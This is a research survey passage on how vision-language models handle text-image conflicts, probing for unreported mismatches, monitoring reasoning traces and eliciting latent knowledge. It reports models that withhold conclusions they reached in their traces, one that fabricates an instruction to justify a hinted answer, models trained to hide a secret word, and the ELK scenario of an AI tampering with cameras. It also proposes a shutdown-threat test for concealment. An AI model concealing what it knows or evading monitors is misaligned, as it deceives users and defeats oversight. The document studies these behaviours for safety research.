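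Models don't always use this opportunity. The models Shalankin tested still followed the printed ratings when they reasoned before answering. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning traces of 18 VLMs after each step and checked which answer was most probable at that point. Many models settled on an answer early and then reinforced it. With no limit on reasoning length, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking settled on its final answer after a median of six steps when it was right, but after only one when it was wrong.

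### Conflict in the input and conflict at a step

Tang, Wang and colleagues probed more than 7,500 reasoning traces from three models in *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*. Two of them, R1-Onevision and Ocean-R1, are 7-billion-parameter models built on Qwen2.5-VL, and the third is an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2-Vision trained to reason. Any misleading text was in the prompt.

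Each input contained one of three types of conflict. About 1,000 inputs had image–text conflicts, pairing a photograph with a passage of 80 to 150 words that contradicted at least three visible facts. Others had no misleading text but included an AI-generated image that conflicted with background knowledge, such as a boat sailing on desert sand. In the rest, the text conflicted with background knowledge because it listed false answers to a factual question, such as whether a heart attack is the same as a cardiac arrest.

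The team distinguishes input conflicts from active ones. An *input conflict* (the paper's "objective conflict") exists whenever two sources disagree, regardless of how the model uses them. An *active conflict* ("effective conflict") exists at a step where the model relies on incompatible information. If an image shows a tram and the text calls it a bus, the input conflict is there throughout, but it may become active only when the model reasons about the vehicle. By the team's labels, active conflicts appeared in 82% to 90% of the image–text traces, depending on the model, but in only 1.7% to 3.2% of their tokens.

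### What the probe detects

At each token, a linear probe classified the hidden state as no conflict or one of the three conflict types. The paper reports an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 93.2% to 98.8%, depending on the class. These figures are for short claims within the trace, not single tokens, and each claim's score is the highest probability the probe gave at any of its tokens. The printed formula also uses the claim's true label to choose which class's probability to take, which a detector could not do while the model is writing.

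Conflicts are harder to detect at the level of single tokens. In the paper's breakdown, the probe missed 46.6% of conflict tokens and wrongly flagged 11.3% of the others. If 5% of tokens are in conflict, roughly typical of this benchmark, the probe would correctly flag about 27 of every 1,000 tokens and wrongly flag about 107.

Tang and colleagues also trained a nonlinear probe, a small network with three hidden layers. They conclude that it adds little over a linear probe and that conflicts are therefore linearly separable. The table shows how well each probe distinguished conflict-free claims from conflicting ones (AUC in per cent).

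| Model | Single tokens, linear | Single tokens, nonlinear | Whole claims, linear | Whole claims, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 76.8 | 95.7 | 93.2 | 97.3 |
| Ocean-R1 | 78.5 | 97.8 | 95.0 | 99.2 |
| Llama 3.2-Vision | 79.6 | 96.1 | 93.9 | 97.2 |

The nonlinear probe was 16 to 19 points better than the linear probe at making this basic distinction for single tokens, but the linear probe did about as well or better at recognising particular types of conflict. For image–text conflicts, the linear probe reached 97.2% to 98.8% on whole claims and at least 95% on single tokens within them.

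A probe may be able to recognise the type without detecting a conflict, though. Each type came from its own set of questions with its own style of prompt, so a probe could learn to recognise which set a question came from. If a third of the claims without an image–text conflict came from the same set as those with one, a probe that recognised only the set would have an AUC of 83% for image–text conflicts. The benchmark has no matching inputs with true passages, and the team did not train a comparison probe on the words of the trace alone.

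In the two 7-billion-parameter models, the signal was clearest in layers 15 to 22 of 28. In the Llama model, it stayed strong up to layer 39, which the team chose for its main probe. The paper describes the signal as concentrated in "mid-to-late layers" in all three models and places layer 39 at 78% of the Llama model's depth. But it lists 40 layers for that model, so layer 39 is almost at the output, and a probe there may largely be detecting the words the model is about to write.

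### Labels taken from the written trace

GPT-5 used the image, the prompt and a reference answer to label the model's text. It split the text into short factual claims, about 155,000 in all, and labelled each as supported or as one of the three types of conflict. Every token in a claim got that claim's label. Three people checked about a tenth of the labels. The paper reports how well they agreed with one another (κ = 0.87, where 1 is perfect), but not how often they agreed with GPT-5.

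The paper defines an active conflict as an internal state, but the labels come from what the model wrote. GPT-5 had no access to the hidden states, so a reader could find every conflict in the training data by comparing the trace with the image and the prompt.

In one of the paper's examples, a typed description states that an electric sightseeing bus caught fire on a coastal road and that no animals were involved, but the photograph shows a horse-drawn tram. In its trace, the model writes that the image shows a tram, not an electric bus, and calls this a contradiction. It then rejects the claims about the fire, the siren and the animals. Its final answer repeats that the vehicle is a horse-drawn tram.

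According to the paper, the probe's conflict predictions in this trace cluster around words such as "electric" and "fire". The model wrote these words while rejecting the description, so the probe detected a conflict that the model was already discussing openly. The prompt also included instructions to identify contradictions and trust the image over the text.

Suppose the model had written "an electric bus is parked by the sea" and answered on that basis. GPT-5 should still label "electric" as a conflict, because the image contradicts it. A signal at that word would be much more interesting, since neither the trace nor the answer mentions a disagreement. A researcher would also have to test the same description with a photograph of an electric bus, to show that the probe wasn't just recognising words copied from the description. If the trace never mentioned the vehicle, GPT-5 would have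 no claim to label, so a probe that detected the mismatch would be marked wrong.

Another example in the paper is closer to an unreported conflict, although it involves no misleading text. The image shows blue apples, and the question is whether it contains any. The model lists blue among the colours of the fruit, then writes that the apples are red and answers no. It never mentions that blue apples would be unusual. The probe flagged 48 of the 140 tokens in the labelled claims as conflicts between image and background knowledge. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model registered the blue, but that its knowledge of apples then overrode the colour in the image. However, the model may have attributed the blue to another fruit, and the probe may have detected uncertainty about the colour or a typical kind of error.

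A test for hidden conflicts would need labels that don't depend on the trace. The true and false passages in Conflict-VQA would provide them, as long as the probe used hidden states from before the disputed detail first appears in the trace. The important cases would be the traces that contain no objection to the false passage.

### Steering away from conflict

The team then tried to change the models' behaviour in three ways. Representation steering adds a fixed vector to the hidden state at one layer. To reduce conflict, this vector points from the average state of conflict tokens towards the average state of conflict-free ones. A second method compares the scores for the next word with those for a blank image and amplifies the difference. The third, probe-guided control, takes the five most probable next tokens and picks the one with the highest

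score = (1 − α) log p + αP₀

where p is the token's normal probability, P₀ is the probe's estimate that the model would be free of conflict after writing it, and α is 0.6. With made-up numbers, suppose "electric" has p = 0.6 and P₀ = 0.2, while "horse" has p = 0.3 and P₀ = 0.95. The scores are −0.08 and 0.09, so the model writes "horse".

The table shows the share of tokens that the probe classed as conflicts on the image–text inputs, in per cent.

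| Model | No change | Steering | Blank-image comparison | Probe-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 10 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| Ocean-R1 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.2-Vision | 3 | 4 | 15 | 3 |

The paper's claim that interventions reduce conflict by up to 80% comes from the fall from 10% to 2%. But the same probe selected the words and measured the result, so a large reduction is unsurprising. A separate summary gives a 67% reduction for the Llama model, which doesn't match the rates in this table.

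Fewer conflict tokens may not be an improvement. In the tram example, the probe flagged words the model used to object to the description. Penalising such words could make a model less likely to report the contradiction, and the team doesn't say whether this happened.

An AI judge that checked the models' claims without using the probe provides better evidence. Probe-guided control reduced clear errors by about 30% when it pushed the models towards the source that the benchmark treats as reliable, which is the image in image–text conflicts. Pushing them towards the other source usually had little effect or backfired. Tang and colleagues suggest that models have a built-in preference for the reliable source, and that this preference is easy to strengthen but hard to reverse.

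The probe's training could also explain this asymmetry. GPT-5 labelled the training data under instructions to trust the image whenever sources disagreed, so the probe favours the image in image–text conflicts. Pan and colleagues found no such asymmetry when they shifted the attention of selected heads in Qwen3-VL-8B.

### Contradictions in the trace but not in the answer

A model may also mention a contradiction in its reasoning trace but not in its answer, so someone who sees only the answer won't learn of it. A limited search found no 2026 study that measures how often this happens with contradictions between text and image.

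The closest figures come from *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), which covers a wider range of problems than text–image conflicts. It gave models flawed inputs, including contradictions and ambiguous references, and scored the reasoning and the final answer separately. GPT-4o recognised the input's flaw while reasoning in 40.9% of cases but mentioned it in the final answer in only 17.7%, so it must have left out more than half of the flaws it had recognised. For o3, the gap between reasoning and answer was 14.5 percentage points. Neither model is current, and the overall figures don't show how often the omitted flaw was a text–image contradiction.

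Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2026) give a clear example but do not report how often such cases occur. They used geometry problems in which both the question and the diagram were part of the image, and added a typed hint that named a wrong answer. In one problem, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking worked out from the diagram that the answer was 2√3, option D. It noted that the hint, attributed to a professor, gave C, then checked its calculation and confirmed D. It still answered C, citing an instruction to follow the professor, but the hint contained no such instruction.

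A monitor can miss a conflict even when the trace states it explicitly. The team had another VLM read the traces, sometimes telling it about the hint and sometimes asking only whether the reasoning relied on the image. In the professor example, the monitor detected the hint's influence when it was told about the hint. Without that information, it judged the response to be based on the image, because most of the long trace discussed the diagram.

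In other cases, the trace never mentions the hint. Qwen2.5-VL-7B calculated an angle of 55°, noted that this was not among the options, and chose the hinted 90° without explanation. A reader could tell that the answer didn't follow from the reasoning, but not that the hint was the likely cause. Most hints affected the answers about as much, and the monitor was about as successful, whether the team typed the hint or rendered it in the image. One subtle hint, phrased as a debugging message, clearly influenced most models only when it appeared in the image.

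Models sometimes plan an omission in their reasoning trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes traces in which language models recognise that a hint is wrong, follow it anyway and conceal this in the answer. GPT-OSS-120B, a text-only model, wrote that it would avoid saying in its final reasoning that an option was false. A VLM could do the same with a false caption, but these examples don't show that it does.

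Two other 2026 papers offer criteria that could help measure the rate. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) identifies traces that reach the right visual answer and then switch to the user's wrong one without new visual evidence. *Tri-PvP* (2026) counts a response as acknowledging a conflict only if it says that the sources disagree. Listing a piano in the image and a clarinet in the text isn't enough. Applying this rule to the trace and the answer separately would show how many conflicts are acknowledged only in the trace.

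Such a count would still miss conflicts that never appear in the trace. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) considers the possibility that a misleading trace determines the answer while the image still supports a different one. Its method leaves the trace unchanged but shifts attention from it to the relevant parts of the image when the model gives its final answer.

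## Does an unreported mismatch signal count as knowledge?

A probe may detect that a caption contradicts a photograph even though the model's answer doesn't mention the conflict. Whether the model knows something it isn't reporting depends on what the signal does inside the model and on what the model was asked. The same issue arises in research on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), mostly in thought experiments and text-only models.

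### The vault and two kinds of reporter

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor receives camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and people would approve them because the footage would still look good.

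Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor in some sense "knows" about the tampering, because otherwise it couldn't predict what the camera will show afterwards. This argument doesn't apply to the clock with the note, because a VLM can answer "taxi" just by reading the word, without registering that it is wrong.

To get at the predictor's knowledge, developers could add a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

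- A *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond among those points and answers accordingly.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the footage would believe, and gives that as its answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator disagree only when people would be fooled. If a convincing fake has replaced the diamond, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is there. Training cannot separate the two as long as the labels are correct. If the labellers sometimes make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

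Mismatch probes have a similar problem. In the film-clip study, a probe could do well either by comparing the question with the film or by relying on the question's wording.

### Searching for the truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid the problem by using no labels at all. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), completes each yes/no question in both ways, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It collects a hidden state for each version and subtracts the average state of all versions with the same ending, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. A linear probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "yes" and p⁻ for "no". Training minimises this loss, averaged over all questions:

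L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term penalises uncertainty, where neither probability is close to 0. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the terms are 0.01 and 0.04. If both probabilities are 0.5, the first term is zero but the second is 0.25. The method sorts answers into two groups but does not identify which group is true, so Burns and colleagues scored it using the more accurate of the two possible labellings.

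CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five language models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also ran a test closer to text–image conflict, in which they misled the model by beginning the prompt with questions followed by wrong answers. The accuracy of the model UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model scored 82.1% before and 83.8% after. The hidden states still contained the right answers to many questions that the model now got wrong.

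The main objection is that a probe can minimise the loss without tracking truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe for any yes/no property of the questions can do this. For example, let h be 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the rest, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question. The proof shows only that such probes can exist, so they also ran experiments to test whether training finds them.

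In one experiment, the probes had to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, while many of the probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In another experiment, the prompt stated that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Simpler methods that look only for the most prominent difference gave similar results, which suggests that CCS also finds whatever is most prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the problem to the assumption that knowledge is the most prominent feature left once the yes/no difference is removed.

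The note on the clock resembles Alice's opinion. If a researcher applied CCS to the question "Is this a taxi?" for many objects with notes, the probe might learn what the photograph shows or what the note claims, and either could give an equally low loss. The researcher would need labels to tell which it had learned.

### Five tests for knowing

For a mismatch signal, it is more useful to ask how many of the following tests it passes than whether it is knowledge:

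1. A linear probe can decode it in a balanced design, where neither the object nor the word alone gives away the answer.
2. The probe also works for words and objects that it did not encounter in training.
3. The text alone does not explain the probe's success. A classifier that has only the text, or a probe on the same model without the image, does clearly worse.
4. Strengthening or erasing the signal changes the model's behaviour.
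5. The model can report the mismatch when someone asks, and its report depends on the signal.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four related criteria for treating an internal representation as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Accuracy corresponds roughly to the decodability test, uniformity to the test on new words and objects, and use to the behaviour test. According to the paper, neither accuracy nor coherence is enough on its own, because many internal structures could be approximately coherent without being beliefs.

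Probes for the object, the word and the mismatch should also agree with one another, even when the model misreads the photograph. Suppose a model misidentifies a round clock as a plate, and the note reads "plate". A mismatch signal based on the model's own identification of the object should then indicate a match, although the correct label is "mismatch". If the probe agreed with the label instead, it would be drawing on something other than that identification. Most probing experiments score disagreement with the label as an error, but here it is good evidence that the probe tracks the model's own identification.

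### Is a successful probe reading a belief?

The best argument that an unreported mismatch signal counts as knowledge comes from experiments that change hidden states. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reviews research which found that language models represent truth as a roughly linear direction, and that intervening along this direction can make them more truthful. A representation that tracks the truth and also influences the model's answers functions at least partly as a belief. A linear probe's success in a balanced design also supports this view, since it shows that the model did some of the work of comparing the image with the text.

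However, being able to decode a mismatch is weak evidence that the model knows about it. A powerful enough classifier could detect the wrong note from the pixels alone, yet nobody would say that the image file knows about it. Hidden states also retain much that is irrelevant to the task. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three VLMs whether an image contained a certain object, such as a blue sphere. Linear probes could also decode the sphere's material, the colours of other objects and how many there were, with near-perfect accuracy for nearly everything except the object's position. Some of this information remained in the scores for the first word of the answer. A decodable mismatch may likewise be information that the model retains but doesn't use.

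Some philosophers would reject the question because, on many accounts, belief depends on how one tends to act and answer and doesn't require any particular internal representation. If a model calls the clock a taxi, goes on to discuss its fare and denies that the label is wrong, on such an account it doesn't believe the label is wrong, whatever a probe finds. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* deliberately departs from these accounts because it aims to find beliefs inside the model. On the accounts based on behaviour, the last two tests would matter most for the clock.

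The signal could also represent a belief that isn't the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues expect that future unsupervised methods will still struggle to distinguish a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates. A VLM might similarly represent what the writer of the note believes, so a probe that decodes "taxi" wouldn't show that the model shares that belief.

### How much of the success belongs to the probe

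Hewitt and Liang raised a more technical worry in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their own skill as well as on their materials. To measure the skill, they train a similar probe on a *control task* with random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the resulting measure as

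selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In the sticky-note case, a researcher could give each combination of object and word a fixed random label, so that a clock with "taxi" might be labelled 1 and a clock with "bread" 0. If a probe reached 95% accuracy on the true labels and 90% on the random ones, its selectivity, the difference between the two, would be only five points, and it might have memorised the combinations. Hua and colleagues use "selectivity" for an unrelated measure of source tracking.

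However, low selectivity doesn't always mean a probe is bad. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that predicted randomly assigned part-of-speech labels with 74.5% accuracy, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can account for success on random labels. If every occurrence of a word gets the same random label, a hidden state that identifies the word already contains the information the probe needs.

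A control is more informative when it tests for the shortcut a probe is most likely to use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will help a model reach the answer when patched into another run. States from early in the chain help more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. To test for this, one control shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes did better than this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

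A researcher could apply the same idea to the sticky notes by shuffling the labels "match" and "mismatch" only among photographs whose notes have the same word. A probe that relies on the word would do no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. This control complements the film-clip study's residualised probes, but neither tests whether the model uses the signal.

### Four explanations of silence

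Suppose a user asks a VLM what the clock photograph shows, and the model answers "taxi" without mentioning the conflict. There are at least four possible explanations:

- **No comparison.** The model recognised the word, and perhaps the clock too, but never related one to the other.
- **Unused comparison.** The hidden states contain a mismatch signal, but it has no effect on the answer or on any report.
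- **No call for a report.** The model could have reported the mismatch, but the question asked only what the photograph shows.
- **Withheld report.** The question called for a report and the model could have given one, but something suppressed it.

The table shows the evidence that would support each explanation.

| Explanation | Mismatch probe during the original question | Answer to "Does the note fit the object?" | Further evidence |
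|---|---|---|---|
| No comparison | Fails in a balanced design | May be right, if the new question prompts a comparison | The probe works only once the question asks for a comparison |
| Unused comparison | Succeeds | Close to chance | Changing the signal affects neither answers nor reports |
| No call for a report | Succeeds | Right | Changing the signal changes the answer to the direct question |
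| Withheld report | Succeeds | Wrong, or right only under some conditions | Reports return when researchers remove whatever suppresses them |

Asking the model directly about the mismatch is the easiest test, but the question may prompt a comparison that the model hadn't made before. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the model had registered the mismatch when it answered "taxi". The probe has to use hidden states from the original question. In models that receive the image before the question, a mismatch probe that worked on the image tokens would show that the model had related the word to the object before it read any question.

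A probe's failure to find a mismatch signal is, on its own, weak evidence that the model did not compare the text with the image. The evidence is stronger if the same probe succeeds at the same tokens when the model is prompted to compare them.

Changing the signal can also affect the model's answer without affecting whether it reports the conflict. According to the coloured-shapes study, detecting a conflict and resolving it are separate processes. A signal might help the model choose between "clock" and "taxi" without making it more likely to mention the conflict, so researchers need to measure both the answer and the report.

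### Why concealment needs more than silence

A probe can detect a mismatch that the model doesn't report when asked, either because the model doesn't use the comparison in its answer or because it withholds the report. These cases can look the same, but only withholding the report would be concealment. To establish concealment, researchers would have to show that the model can report the mismatch, that the question called for a report, and that the omission depends on the consequences of reporting.

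Researchers could test whether a model is withholding a mismatch it could report by keeping the photograph and the question the same and changing only the consequences. One prompt might mention that the model's operator will switch it off if it contradicts a label, and another that the operator will switch it off if it overlooks a wrong label. If reports became rarer only under the first prompt, while the mismatch signal stayed as strong, the model would be withholding something it could have reported. A false statement that the label fits the photograph would be stronger evidence of this than an omission.

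Even that result would need careful interpretation, because a prompt about contradicting labels may work as an instruction, and a model that keeps quiet because the user asked it to isn't deceiving that user. The reasoning traces in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* include a text-only model's plan to leave a fact out of its answer, which is much closer to evidence of concealment than any probe result. No such plan appears in the experiments with captions, coloured shapes or film clips.

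### Models trained to keep a secret

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built concealment into text-only models to study it with more certainty. They trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a game like Taboo, in which the model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. Each copy had its own word, such as "smile", which appeared in neither the training conversations nor the prompts, so the model had to infer it from examples of hints. The model also learned not to confirm the word if a user guessed it.

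This design settles two points that remain open for the clock. The model must use information about the word, because its hints fit, and it doesn't say the word because it was trained not to. Although the model never states the word, it can often be inferred from the hints. When another language model read them, it guessed the word at least once in ten attempts for 95% of the secret-word models.

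Asking for the word directly never worked, and prompts written to trick the models worked for 17.5% of them. Starting the model's answer with a phrase such as "My secret word is" worked for 15% before the game and 70% after a few turns of play. Cywiński and colleagues also applied the logit lens at layer 32 and averaged the probabilities over the model's response, excluding words that appeared in the response. The secret word ranked first for 35% of the models and in the top five for 75%. One success in ten attempts was again enough to count. Features from a sparse autoencoder, which works like the sparse dictionaries in the CLIP experiments, put the word in the top five for 55%.

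These figures show that the researchers' methods often failed to read the secret, even though it was a single word and they knew it was there. A text–image mismatch would be harder to find because no single word obviously expresses it. Success with these models also doesn't show that a probe for mismatches would find concealed knowledge, since a VLM that answers "taxi" has usually had no training to hide anything.

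### Asking another model to read the activations

A probe answers one question that a researcher has chosen beforehand. Newer methods use a second language model, a *verbaliser*, to describe activations in ordinary language. In principle, a researcher could insert the activations for the clock photograph into a verbaliser and ask whether the image contains a contradiction.

An *activation oracle* is a verbaliser trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, tested such oracles on secret-word models built from Qwen3-8B. When the more cooperative models were giving hints, an oracle trained only on activations from the original Qwen named the secret word in 93% of cases. It did worse on models trained to refuse questions about the secret.

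Training an oracle on activations from the model it has to read made it worse at naming the secret word. For cooperative models trained purely on the game, the original oracle named the word in 94% of cases, averaged over concepts and types of prompt. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret scored 71%, and those trained on a model with the same secret scored 35%. Bersia and Gaintseva could still decode the missing word from the specialised oracle's hidden states, so the oracle failed at putting the information into words.

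The oracle itself thus came to register something without reporting it, although nobody had set out to make it keep a secret. Training can make a model selectively fail to report something without any motive. The experiment also shares a familiar weakness of mismatch probes. The probes on the secret-word models were almost perfect, but examples from the same models appeared in both the training and test data. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge that the probes may have detected which model an example came from instead of the secret word.

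A verbaliser can also give an answer that the activations don't contain. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, define privileged information as what one can learn from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. They compared two verbalisation methods, LIT and Patchscopes, with a model that received only the original text. On six sets of factual questions, such as what a country's currency is, LIT and the text-only Llama 3 both averaged 64%, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. Such questions can't show whether a verbaliser reads anything from the activations beyond the input.

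They then trained target models on facts about invented people. When even the countries and foods were invented, both verbalisation methods scored zero, although the target model had learned the facts. In the reverse test, they gave a verbaliser these facts and withheld them from the target. The verbaliser's accuracy should have been zero, but it ranged from 12% to 50%, depending on the method and the question. Some of the correct answers could be guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible values and Patchscopes had several attempts, but none came from the target's knowledge of the people.

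In the clock example, a verbaliser might report a contradiction that the VLM never registered. If the activations encode "clock" and "taxi" separately, the verbaliser could read both and make the comparison itself. A control could add the hidden state for a clock with a blank note to the hidden state for an otherwise blank page with the word "taxi", then give the result to the verbaliser. If it reported a contradiction there too, its reports would not be evidence that the VLM had compared the two.

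### Used but not available for report

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, along with a summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models*. Their experiments bear on the difference between using information and being able to report it. For each layer ℓ, they measured how a small change in the hidden state h affects the final-layer hidden states at the same and later positions, then averaged the effect over 1,000 texts to get a matrix J_ℓ. Applying the model's output layer to J_ℓh ranks the words that h makes the model likely to say, now or later. They call this method the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix.

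At any moment, only about 25 words are active enough to matter. Gurnee and colleagues use the term *J-space* for the part of the hidden state that combinations of these words can describe. The J-space accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance in the vectors they extracted for individual concepts, but it had most of the influence on what the model reported. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and then swapped the chosen concept for another. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the five most probable answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

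The J-space also matters for reasoning that the model doesn't write down. Completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires identifying the animal as a spider. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changed the answer from 8 to 6.

Some uses of information bypass the J-space. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, but it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text. In another experiment, the model continued a text whose lines had a certain length. It broke the lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When the model was asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared at many positions, and swapping them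 changed the answer.

A mismatch signal could behave in the same way. It might make the model less certain in choosing between "clock" and "taxi" but stay outside the part of the hidden state that supports reports. The model would then pass the behaviour test and fail the report test without withholding anything. The line-length experiment also confirms that a direct question can make information reportable that wasn't reportable before.

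These experiments used text, so they don't show how VLMs treat a mismatch between a word and an object. The J-lens is also limited to concepts that a single token can express. But a researcher could compare its output at the end of the question for clocks labelled "clock" and clocks labelled "taxi", looking for words such as "wrong" or "contradiction". If those words appeared only with the wrong labels, and swapping them for "correct" reduced reports of a mismatch, the signal would have passed the two tests that most studies omit.

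### The sticky note as a test of ELK

Anyone can check the clock example by looking at the photograph, whereas nobody can check whether the diamond in the vault is real. Researchers can produce thousands of conflicts, hide the labels from a method such as CCS, and then use them to test whether it found the truth, the note's claim or some irrelevant feature. They can also pair every object with every word and vary how obvious the conflict is.

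Because people can see that the note is wrong, this case lacks the hardest part of the ELK problem. A human simulator would report the mismatch just as a direct translator would. The deception also differs from the one in the vault, where the footage itself is misleading and only the predictor's understanding of events reveals the tampering. The photograph of the clock contains all the evidence needed to reject the note.

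Researchers could recreate part of the difficulty by showing the labellers less than the model, for example by giving the labellers blurred photographs and the VLM sharp ones. The labellers would notice that "airplane" is wrong for a horse, but might accept "blue" for a maroon shirt. Researchers could train a reporter only on pairs that the labellers judge correctly, then ask it about conflicts they would miss. A direct translator would report these conflicts, while a human simulator would accept the text. Researchers could check the answers against the sharp photographs to see which of the two the training had produced. This test wouldn't cover truths that no human can label, but it would show whether a reporter can go beyond its labellers' knowledge.

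Ordinary text–image conflicts also give a model no motive to mislead. Researchers could at least build in misleading behaviour, using an approach like that of the secret-word models. They could train a VLM to deny that any note is wrong, but also to sort the photographs by whether their notes fit. The sorting would prove that the model uses the mismatch, and the denials would be false by design. However, the model would deny the mismatch only because its training rewarded denials, so a method that exposed its false denials might fail on a system that works out for itself when misleading people is useful. Cywiński and colleagues note a similar limitation in their own work and call for tests on models with more complex secrets, such as hidden objectives.
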